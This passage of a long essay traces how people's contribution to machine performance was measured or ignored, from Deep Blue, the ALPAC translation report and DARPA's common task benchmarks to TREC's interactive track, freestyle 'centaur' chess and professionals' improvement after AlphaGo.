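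Kasparov could not believe that Deep Blue had found one of its moves in the second game, and he suggested that a person had supplied it. The complaint was serious because such help would have voided the result, whereas months of help from Benjamin did not. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, found a flaw in its first choice and switched. No evidence of cheating emerged, but IBM refused to hand over the machine's records during the match, so Kasparov could not check. When he played another program in 2003, the rules required its operator to give the arbiter the log after every game, according to ChessBase's *Man vs Computer*.

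Deep Blue's engineers were more open than headline writers about the human role in the machine's play. Tan called the 1996 match "one person using a brain versus many people using a tool". According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, Hsu also rejected the idea of man against machine and described a contest between one outstanding man and the people who had programmed the computer.

### Why the duel made a better story

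Audiences paid to watch what appeared to be a machine playing chess long before any machine could play. The Mechanical Turk, a figure in robes and a turban built in 1770, toured for 84 years and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. A strong player hid inside and moved the pieces using magnets and a mechanical arm. The exhibitors had to conceal him because audiences came to see a machine play by itself.

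AI researchers also knew the value of a match between a person and a machine. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers then arranged for him to play MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he lost. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and the game had no bearing on his main argument about the limits of AI. But a computing bulletin ran a headline celebrating his loss, and researchers used it for years to deflect criticism.

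IBM did this on a much larger scale. The 1997 match was played on a set built for television that looked like a professor's study. More than 300 journalists were accredited for a press room that IBM had planned for 90, and *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Tech Monitor described a fact sheet that compared the players like heavyweight boxers, listing Deep Blue at 1.4 tons and Kasparov at 176 pounds.

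Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM estimated it got over $250 million in free advertising from the 1996 match and $500 million from the rematch. The company had reason to estimate generously, but even a tenth of the second figure would be about 45 times the rematch's $1.1 million prize fund. IBM lost in 1996, so the contest evidently brought publicity whoever won.

A match between a human and a computer is easy to report because it has two named opponents, a date and an uncertain result, and every reader is on one of the sides. A partnership between a player and a computer has no loser, and nobody can report how much the computer helped until the player has played both with and without it. Journalists could have reported from the same facts that engineers and grandmasters had used a computer to beat the world champion. This would have been closer to Hsu's view, but it would not have supported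 a headline about the brain's last stand.

Shannon chose chess in 1950 for scientific reasons, but publicity helps explain why a company kept paying for these contests after many researchers had lost interest. In the 1970s an official at the Pentagon's research agency asked McCarthy to make sure that a student's dissertation on chess did not acknowledge the agency's support. By 1997 McCarthy suspected that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. Kasparov asked IBM for a rematch of ten games, which would have measured Deep Blue's strength better than six, but IBM took the machine apart.

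## 1966 to 2012: shared test sets and the removal of the user

Chess players could rate programs long before the programs played well. Researchers working on translation and speech had no such scale, so their funders had to judge them by demonstrations and promises. In 1966 a US committee tried to judge machine translation more rigorously by measuring translators who worked with a machine. The results were so poor that the government largely stopped paying for the research. When serious funding returned twenty years later, funders used tests that did not involve users.

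### Correcting the machine's Russian

US agencies had supported research on computer translation, mostly of Russian scientific papers, for about a decade when they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as producing useful text "without recourse to human translation or editing". It concluded that nobody had yet machine-translated general scientific text by that definition. A Georgetown University project still needed people to correct its output after eight years of work, and the Air Force also needed people to correct the computer output it used.

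Translators call this correction post-editing. It makes the translator and the computer a team, and the committee compared such teams with ordinary translators on quality, speed and cost. To judge quality, it relied on a test in which people read three English versions of the same Russian documents: a human translation, the computer's raw output and the post-edited output.

| Compared with human translation | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
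|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | −10% | −21% | −29% |
| Physics, post-edited | −3% | −11% | −13% |
| Earth sciences, raw output | −16% | −21% | −25% |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | −5% | −11% | −23% |

The editors improved the machine's translations in every comparison, so the human contribution was positive. But readers still did worse with the edited translations than with a human translator's, so uplift was negative.

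The Air Force system was also slow, taking 109 days on average to deliver a document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words. Machine translation with post-editing cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators and $33 for contractors. A government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts preferred its text. According to an appendix published by the National Academies, post-editing and assembling the final copy made up over 70% of the machine system's cost, so a faster computer would have saved little.

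The committee also ran a small trial, described in the National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, in which 23 translators translated one passage of a Russian book and post-edited another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both, and the committee reported that post-editing took as long as translation. But the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Some of this is probably chance, since anyone who did unusually well on the first passage was likely to do less well on the second. However, the fastest translator worked almost five times as fast as the slowest, which is too wide a range to be luck, so the machine probably did help the slower translators and slow down the faster ones. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the trial inconclusive and notes that the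 committee emphasised its negative side.

The best result came from a much simpler program. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer looked up the technical terms in a document and printed their German equivalents in the order they appeared. Four translators each did one text with this glossary and another with ordinary reference works. They took 66% longer on average without the glossary, and made a third fewer errors with it. The sample was tiny, but the gain in speed was large. The program could not translate a sentence, so a machine-only test would have ranked it below every system the committee examined.

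ALPAC therefore recommended more work on aids for human translators, as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*. But most people remembered its verdict on machine translation. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". He also thinks its impact can be exaggerated. Two university projects continued into the 1970s, and several others, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding or closed before the report appeared. The committee's much-repeated figure of $20 million spent in ten years included computer equipment and work abroad, and he estimates that US translation research cost closer to $12–13 million.

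### "Mad inventors"

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, "Whither Speech Recognition?" According to a retrospective of the same name (Furui, 2015), he argued that people hear only some of what is said and guess the rest, which is why a native speaker can follow a conversation on a noisy train when a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

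Pierce also criticised how researchers behaved. He wrote that the field attracted funders in the same way as "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and that its researchers acted like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite as a result. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based partly on 45 interviews, write that Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one last speech programme in the early 1970s.

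Pierce was rude, but he had identified a real problem. In the early 1980s, managers at the Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, often lacked the expertise to assess the AI work they funded. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, they judged it partly by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at researchers' presentations.

### The common task method

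DARPA's answer was to make researchers compete on the same test. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Koch and Peterson name Allen Sears, who proposed the method in 1985, and Charles Wayne, who organised the first competition in 1987. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, credit Wayne alone and date the change to 1986. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. In speech recognition, the common task method worked like this:

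1. DARPA chose a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing recorded speech.
2. People made the recordings and wrote out the correct words, and every team received part of this material to develop its program.
3. The organisers kept the rest hidden, so that no team could adjust its program to fit the answers.
4. Each program transcribed the hidden recordings, and the organisers calculated the share of words it had got right.
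5. They compared the scores, the winner received funding, and all the teams had to share their methods before trying again.

The US standards agency, NIST, ran the evaluations as a neutral party. Nobody used the transcripts for anything. If someone had corrected them during the test, the score would have depended on how well that person could hear. DARPA therefore had to rule out human help to know what the program it was paying for had achieved, whereas Turing had ruled it out because he was asking whether a machine could think.

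The score was crude because it counted correct words and ignored meaning. If a doctor dictated "do not give the patient aspirin", a program that missed "not" would get five words out of six, the same as one that missed "the". Researchers knew this, but they could use the score to settle arguments that years of debate had not. In the 1987 competition, a Carnegie Mellon University program that followed hand-written rules competed against a statistical program from the company BBN, which had learned from recordings which words were most likely to have produced a given sound. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it beat the rule-based system narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined.

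One researcher complained that the testing regime was like being back in first grade. But teams soon began testing their own programs every hour, using an automatic score to see immediately whether their latest change had helped. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

Researchers had shared test data before. In the early 1960s two engineers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. They used the cards to test other researchers' methods of reading handwriting. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, got 19.6%. One of those inventors, Bledsoe, later developed his program using the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which Orr and Kang think was probably the first documented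 use of separate training and test data. Highleyman mailed the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping, and warned that they were an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard.

### What counted as progress

Koch and Peterson argue that the common task method changed what counted as progress in AI. Scientists in most fields judge a contribution slowly, through peer review and later use, and weigh its accuracy against its simplicity, cost and how much it explains. Early AI researchers tried to work this way but split into rival schools that could not settle their disagreements. With benchmarks, progress meant a higher score on a task, usually one chosen by someone outside the field. Over time, the main machine-learning conferences came to almost require a record score for publication. Tables showing only accuracy replaced graphs showing how much data a program needed to reach a given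 accuracy.

Koch and Peterson mainly regret the loss of variety in methods. They do not list usefulness to people among the things benchmarks displaced. In most of AI, benchmarks could not have displaced it, because the rival schools had not tested their programs with users either. Users disappeared from the measurements in fields such as translation, where evaluators had once counted hours, dollars and readers' mistakes.

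The Netflix Prize showed that a system could score better without being more useful in practice. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. About 40,000 teams entered. The winners reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result. Orr and Kang explain that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then Netflix had also begun streaming films, so it could see what customers watched and had less need to predict their ratings.

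### Scoring people who search

One branch of the US evaluations did try to keep the user. In 1992 DARPA and NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of programs that search large collections of documents. In the main tasks, a program received a written topic and returned documents, which the organisers scored against human judgements of relevance. People usually search by trying a query, looking at the results and trying another, so from the third conference TREC also had an interactive track, in which volunteers used the systems to find answers and researchers studied what they found and how they searched.

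Comparing systems was hard because each research group tested its own system with its own volunteers. Searchers at one university might do better than those at another because their system was better or because they were better at searching. In 1997 the organisers tried to solve this by giving every site the same second system as a control. If one site's searchers scored 60 with their own system and 50 with the control, while another's scored 65 and 60, the first system added 10 points and the second added 5, so the first helped more despite its lower score.

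Each site also had to separate the effect of its system from the effects of its searchers and topics. It used a Latin square, a schedule in which one searcher used the new system for the first half of the topics and the control for the rest, while the next searcher did the opposite. This way, the site tested both systems with every searcher and on every topic.

Nine sites tested 12 systems this way, as Lagergren and Over describe in *Comparing Interactive Information Retrieval Systems Across Sites*. The volunteers searched 210,158 articles from the *Financial Times* for information on six topics. Over (1998), in *TREC-6 Interactive Track Report*, found that the choice of topic mattered most, because some topics were much harder than others. There was statistical evidence that the systems differed overall, but after correcting for the 66 pairwise comparisons, he could not show that any one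 system was better than any other.

The following year the organisers dropped comparisons between sites and adopted a design that supported comparisons only within each site, described in Over's *TREC-7 Interactive Track Report*. The next two conferences kept it. NIST's *Interactive Track*, a slide on the design, gives a minimum of 12 searchers per site, up from 8. This was better science, but it could no longer produce a ranking, and rankings were what attracted researchers to the other evaluations. The number of groups fell from nine to eight, then seven, then six by the ninth conference, according to Hersh and Over in *The TREC-9 Interactive Track Report*.

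By 2008 the track was over. The Noisy Channel's blog post *Multiple-Query Sessions* (2008) mentions its "demise" and calls it short-lived, though it lasted at least seven conferences. Judging by the falling numbers, groups seem to have found it too much work for what they learned, but the organisers may have had other reasons for ending it.

From 2011 to 2014, TREC ran a session track that evaluated search over a series of queries instead of one, as Carterette, Clough and colleagues describe in *Evaluating retrieval over sessions*. Organisers supplied records of what people had typed and clicked, so teams could repeat the test without finding new volunteers. But the records could not show how people would react to a new system's results, which is what the interactive track had set out to study.

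### The price of a person

The arithmetic was against the interactive track. To compare two groups of people, one with a new system and one without, a researcher needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / d²

people in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16.

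Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the new system adds 5. Each group needs 16 × 400 / 25 = 256 people. Testing the next system takes another 256, even if the researcher reuses the results of the group that worked without a system. If a system adds only 2.5 points, each group needs 1,024 people.

If a program scores 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A test of this size can reliably distinguish two programs about 1.2 points apart. Detecting the same gap between two groups of people with the spread above would take about 4,400 people in each group. Writing the questions and answers can be expensive, but people only have to do it once. A team can then test a new program every hour for the price of the computing. Volunteers have to be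 paid again for each test, and they still know the answers they learned last time.

A Latin square reduces the number of people needed, because each person's score with one system can be compared with their own score with the other. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the 5-point difference takes about 128 people in total instead of 512. But on the same assumptions, a study with 12 searchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points. TREC's searchers may have varied less than assumed here, but it is not surprising that small groups of them could not rank 12 systems.

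These figures explain why nobody used people to test every small improvement, but not why researchers so seldom tested with people at all. Large effects can be detected with far fewer participants. On the same assumptions, 16 people per group are enough for a 20-point difference. Researchers could have used automatic scores from day to day and run a trial with users every few years, once the programs had changed a great deal. Adding another 10,000 questions to the benchmark could not have replaced such a trial, which is why some researchers have since proposed testing with users again.

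On balance, the common task method helped speech recognition in 1987, when programs were too weak for most people to use and funders had stopped believing researchers. It exposed inflated claims and let an unfashionable method win. The case for leaving users out weakened as the programs improved, but by then careers and conferences depended on the scores.

### ImageNet, 2012

The method's greatest success came in computer vision. ImageNet was a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with the objects in it, and programs competed to name the objects in pictures they had not been trained on. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won with an error rate more than 10 percentage points lower than any rival's. It was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the examples.

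Many researchers had given up on neural networks by then because they were slow and awkward to train. AlexNet's design closely resembled one from 1989, according to Koch and Peterson. The difference was its size. Training on graphics chips made for video games allowed AlexNet to have 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier network. A committee of experts might well have rejected a larger version of an old idea, but a 10-point lead on the same photographs was hard to dispute.

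*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet as the widely accepted start of the shift to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Research on other methods stagnated from 2013. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks, because making small improvements to the winning approach had become the safest way to publish. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ImageNet reliably supported better models for nearly a decade, despite intense competition for higher scores.

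The competition ranked programs against one another, and benchmark builders began routinely adding a human baseline only later. The competition did not involve anyone who needed to know what was in a photograph, though people had done an enormous amount of work labeling the pictures. The researchers could afford this labeling only by hiring people online, often for less than the minimum wage, through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service named after the chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside.

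## 1998 to 2017: chess played by people with computers

While most AI researchers were testing programs without users, some chess players were competing with a computer's help. In June 1998, thirteen months after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov called the format advanced chess and hoped that combining a grandmaster's strategy with an engine's calculation would produce the best chess ever played.

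Kasparov and Topalov played six games with computers, with an hour per player for each game. They could look up past games in a database in only two of the six, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Each man won two games, and they drew the other two. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the engines had protected both players from tactical blunders, so he lost his advantage in calculation. Topalov seems to have gained more from the computer than Kasparov did, though ten games are not many. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either man with a computer played better than the computer would have by itself.

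### Any mix of people and machines

From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments in "freestyle" chess, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments. Anyone could enter with any mix of people and engines, from a grandmaster with friends and many computers to an engine playing alone. Teams and unaided engines played in the same competition, so the results could show what people added.

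At first, people added a lot to the computers' play. Two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, entered the 2005 PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). The seventh was an engine running alone, which lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. The eighth was an anonymous team called ZackS, which played so well that spectators suspected Kasparov was behind it.

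ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire: Steven Cramton, a school soccer coach rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator rated 1398. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague, by 2½–1½. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were. By Elo's formula, an unaided player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about 0.3 points in a hundred games.

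### How two amateurs chose their moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move they listed candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or the engines' shared recommendations. They each analysed different candidates, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They had also studied which kinds of position each engine evaluated poorly.

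They won the final in its third game, after two draws. In the first game, Dobrov had met their usual opening with a sequence of moves they could not refute, so they switched to a backup that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of games on the server. On move 7 they played a more common move than Stephen's usual one, guessing that Dobrov would give the standard reply without much thought, and he did. They could not see him, but his clock showed that he had played his first moves instantly and was now taking two or three minutes over each, so they concluded that he was past the moves he had prepared.

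On move 16 they pushed a pawn that most players would have held back, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. Their preparation ran out on move 18, when they double-checked the queen move Stephen had planned and replaced it with one that kept Black's rook off a useful square. On move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved the queen instead, because Black would then have to put his own queen on a worse square before advancing in the centre. A few moves later Fritz rated Black's position slightly better, but they kept to their plan. By move 34 almost any engine would show that White was winning, and Dobrov resigned on move 58.

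The two amateurs overruled the engines at least once and used them to check everything else. Much of their success came from work they did before the game, including preparing the opening, guessing at Dobrov's reply and learning the engines' faults.

### Was it the process?

Kasparov concluded from the tournament that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

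One tournament cannot establish that ZackS won because of a better process. ZackS took the final with one win and three draws. About 50 teams had entered the qualifier, and people remember the amateurs who won but not those eliminated early. The teams also differed in hardware, preparation and knowledge of engines. Kasparov inferred that the grandmasters' process was worse from the fact that they lost, and nobody tested this by giving the same people two different procedures and comparing the results.

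The champions, ZackS, did less well in later tournaments. Nickel (2006), in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, wrote that they "couldn't keep it up" despite repeated attempts. They came seventh of ten in the final of the fifth tournament. A rating list in Nickel's (2007) *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* ranked them 33rd after 65 games, 138 points behind the leader. By Elo's formula, they could expect to score about 31 points in a hundred games against the leader. Their ranking was still impressive for two weak players in a field with many titled ones.

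The fifth tournament, in 2007, better supports part of Kasparov's claim. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish club player rated 2163, well below grandmaster level, won it. A team led by Anson Williams, a London engineer with no tournament rating, came second. The grandmaster Yuri Solodovnichenko came ninth, though with a slower computer than some of his rivals. Nielsen explained in Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007) that he ran two copies of one engine, one searching as deeply as possible and the other listing alternatives. He said the important skill was knowing which lines the engine neglected.

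Being good at chess did not make someone good at freestyle chess. But people like Nielsen and Cramton were experts in using engines, so calling each of them a "weak human" is misleading.

### Eight hundred and fifty performances

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, judged the players by their moves instead of their results. His University at Buffalo study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compares 850 freestyle performances of at least 100 moves each with 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer tournaments. The other half came from long test matches run by a group called CEGT, and Regan divided these matches into ten-game pieces.

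Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, as the judge. His first measure was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice. His second was the average error, which is how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in Stockfish's own scoring:

average error = (1/n) × Σ (value of best move − value of move played)

The two measures can rank teams differently. Suppose one team matches Stockfish on nine moves out of ten and loses the equivalent of a pawn on the tenth. Its agreement rate is 90% and its average error is 0.10 pawns. A second team matches Stockfish on seven moves out of ten and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the other three. Its agreement rate is lower, at 70%, but its average error is also lower, at 0.03 pawns.

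If freestyle players and engines had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top 100 places. Freestyle players took 85 places when ranked by agreement, and they still led when Regan added engines from the next five years. But when ranked by average error, they did not quite match the engines of their own time. This was also true when he gave less weight to errors in lopsided positions, where all players tend to make larger errors.

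Regan attributes the weaker result to the CEGT matches, whose engines had much lower error than those in other computer events. The CEGT engines also had more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves, while most freestyle players had one hour for the game plus 15 seconds a move. Freestyle teams may also have made a few serious mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, which would worsen their average error much more than their agreement.

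Stockfish was also a limited judge. It rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players did, so some of the "errors" it marked may have been better than its own choice. Regan argues that it was still sensitive to the overall quality of play. An earlier version of his study had used the engine Rybka 3 as judge, but many freestyle teams had consulted earlier versions of Rybka, so agreement between their moves and its choices might have shown only that they used the same program. He switched to Stockfish to reduce this bias. But any engine will mark down a good human idea if its analysis misses the idea's value, and people were supposed to contribute such ideas to the team. The study is good evidence that teams chose strong moves unusually often, but weaker evidence that they played better than engines overall.

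### How the human contribution shrank

Engines playing alone soon began winning the qualifying stages, but they did worse in the finals, where opponents knew whom they would face and could prepare. In 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control won the sixth tournament's qualifier, then came sixth of ten in the final. In its first game there, a human-led team steered it into a sharp opening with a fairly new move. On move 24, the machine's search did not reach far enough to find a sacrifice that White could make on move 30. By move 26 it did, and the machine resigned. Programmers call the limit of an engine's search its horizon, and people could exploit it by planning further ahead.

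Faster computers let engines search further ahead. In that final, one of the three teams that tied for second place let its engine play seven of its nine games without human help. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, noted that ZackS had won two years before Rybka took the computer world championship, and wrote that the amount a person could contribute "keeps shrinking".

The best later evidence comes from a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants and 29 rounds. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 rounds the teams led unaided engines by 53½ to 42½, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. But the teams had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%, an advantage of roughly 30 rating points. An advantage this small over 96 games could easily be luck.

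Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that people helped mainly by gaining an advantage in the opening, and that without one the teams' edge almost disappeared. Even this advantage is hard to credit to the teams alone, because people also prepared the opening moves of the engines that played by themselves. People could also do harm, because they took time to operate the software, misread its output and interrupted analysis that might have found a better move.

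That July the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested whether a strong player could make up for a weak engine. He played four games against Stockfish 5 with help from Rybka 3, which was then six years old. Naroditsky (2014), in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, gives the engines' ratings as about 3290 for Stockfish and 3050 for Rybka, so Rybka's expected score alone was about 0.8 points. Naroditsky and Rybka together scored 0.5.

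Four games are too few to show that he made Rybka play worse, but his notes show how a person might. In the first game he followed Rybka's advice when it was wrong and lost a pawn. In the third he rejected its advice when it was right and gave Stockfish the initiative. His one success came in the last game, when he chose an opening that Rybka rated poorly and blocked the position so completely that Stockfish moved its pieces back and forth for almost 50 moves while still evaluating its own position as better. He could still see something that the engines could not, but it only got him a draw.

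*Cyborg evals* (2026), which proposes tracking the same gap between teams and machines in software engineering, dates the clear human advantage in chess to 2005–2007. It describes 2010–2017 as disputed and reports no advantage after AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero became known in 2017 for beating the chess engine Stockfish, not a team of people and engines. That win didn't test whether people could still improve on an engine's play, so 2017 is only a convenient marker for the end of the human contribution.

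Measuring what people add to engines has become difficult because so many games are drawn. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, most games are now drawn. Most experts believe that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, as Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. If both sides use strong engines for long enough, a player will draw whether they add a little or nothing. Draws would be expected to rise if people no longer contributed anything, but they would also hide a small contribution.

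### A milestone nobody claimed

Researchers in the 1960s had struggled to measure how much a computer added to its user's work, and later evaluations left users out partly because testing them was expensive. Freestyle chess avoided both problems because it had volunteers, prize money, public results and a rating list that included both teams and unaided engines. A team's victory over the best machine could have been reported as a record for human-machine play, but it never got nearly as much attention as Deep Blue.

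Part of the reason is that, according to Regan, designers of chess computers measured success by victory over the best human players. After 1997 computers seemed to have met that standard, and a human-computer team's win over a machine did not test it. Some chess journalists also disliked players getting help from computers. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, called the León match "rather pointless", and Polhill (1998), in *CHESS*, suggested that a world champion who needed a computer to think should consider retiring. The León organisers returned to unaided chess in 2003, after five years in which advanced chess had "a few fans and many critics", according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003).

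Freestyle players were also hard to present as heroes. Many entered under names like Flyingfatman and Spaghetti Chess, and some changed names between events so that opponents could not prepare for them. In 2007 the organisers ordered teams to show their real country's flag and name a leader, partly to get better press coverage. The prize fund was usually $16,000, compared with $1.1 million for Kasparov's rematch with Deep Blue. Any record would have dated quickly, since the next year's engine might match it without human help.

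### What chess can predict

The essayist Gwern Branwen drew a much gloomier lesson from chess than Kasparov had. In a comment that avturchin (2018) shared in *Gwern about centaurs*, he predicted that no useful partnership between people and machines would last more than ten years before the people became a liability. A reader objected that nobody could generalise so easily from games with complete information and a limited set of moves. Branwen replied that, if so, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have used the same games to promote such partnerships.

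He was right that the objection applies to both sides. Chess has a fixed goal, fixed rules and an undisputed result, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. A person who asks for software may not know exactly what they want until they see a first version, and may know things about its users that the machine cannot find out. People could keep contributing to such work even after the machine became better at writing code. Chess doesn't show how long they could do so, but it suggests that someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will eventually make the machine's results worse.

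Even in chess, where the human contribution disappeared, uplift kept growing as engines improved. An amateur who copies a modern engine's moves will play better than any unaided world champion, and gain more from the computer than ZackS did in 2005.

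## 2016 to 2023: Go, human baselines and definitions built on unaided machines

Computers took much longer to master Go than chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Chess programs could judge a position roughly by counting pieces, but nobody had found a similarly simple method for Go. According to DeepMind, the strongest Go programs still played like amateurs after decades of work. DeepMind's program AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016.

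AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that predicted the winner. It first trained on thousands of games between human experts, then improved by playing against itself. People still credited the program for its play, as they had with Deep Blue.

In October 2017 DeepMind also removed human games from the training. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a version of AlphaGo that knew only the rules and began with random moves. Its network suggested moves, a search using the network found better ones, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner. Each improved network made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

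Silver and Hassabis called superhuman performance with "no human input" a long-standing ambition of AI research. They had a practical reason, since human knowledge can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. But doing without people had also become an achievement in itself. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) described self-teaching as "an even more momentous barrier" than beating the champion. People had still designed the network, the search and the training procedure. DeepMind had also improved that design, so the 100–0 score does not show how much difference training on human games made.

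### Professionals with AlphaGo as a partner

DeepMind did try putting people and AlphaGo on the same side. Hassabis and Fan (2017), in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players*, announced a five-day event to be held that May in Wuzhen, China. In "pair Go", two professionals would play each other, each alternating moves with an AlphaGo partner. Five professionals would also play as a team against AlphaGo. But the "centerpiece" was a three-game match between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, which Ke lost 3–0.

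The New York Times' report on the first game, *Google's AlphaGo Defeats Chinese Go Master in Win for A.I* (2017), opened with "It isn't looking good for humanity." A Reuters report in Fortune, *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017), described the series as a test of computers' limits against people. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had said before the match that it wasn't about "man competing with machines", according to The Journal. But it was reasonable for the journalists to present it as a contest, because his company had made a duel the main event and both reports appeared before the pair game.

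In that game, Lian Xiao and his AlphaGo partner beat Gu Li and his AlphaGo partner (Google, 2017). David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, called the game a glimpse of a future in which people with AI would create more than had ever been possible. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) thought it showed that AI could help people find new insights.

Like Kasparov's match in León, the pair Go game could not show what the people added, because no machine played alone. A pair would probably have lost to AlphaGo alone, because the human, the weaker partner, had to choose every second move. In freestyle chess, a player could accept the engine's move whenever they had nothing better.

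### What the professionals learned

Go players gained more from studying with programs than from playing alongside them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a free engine far stronger than any person, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the engine's preferred move. The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

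Players also left known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. Before strong AI, the first move that made a game different from all earlier ones scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 points lower, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60. Memorising the engine's moves cannot explain all of the improvement, because play also improved from move 21 to move 50, and by move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the data.

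The timing of Go players' improvement suggests that they needed a program they could use. They could never run AlphaGo themselves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between professionals and AI changed little after AlphaGo's debut but dropped significantly once open-source programs and analysis tools came out. This is a before-and-after comparison, so slow learning from AlphaGo's published games could explain some of the later gain.

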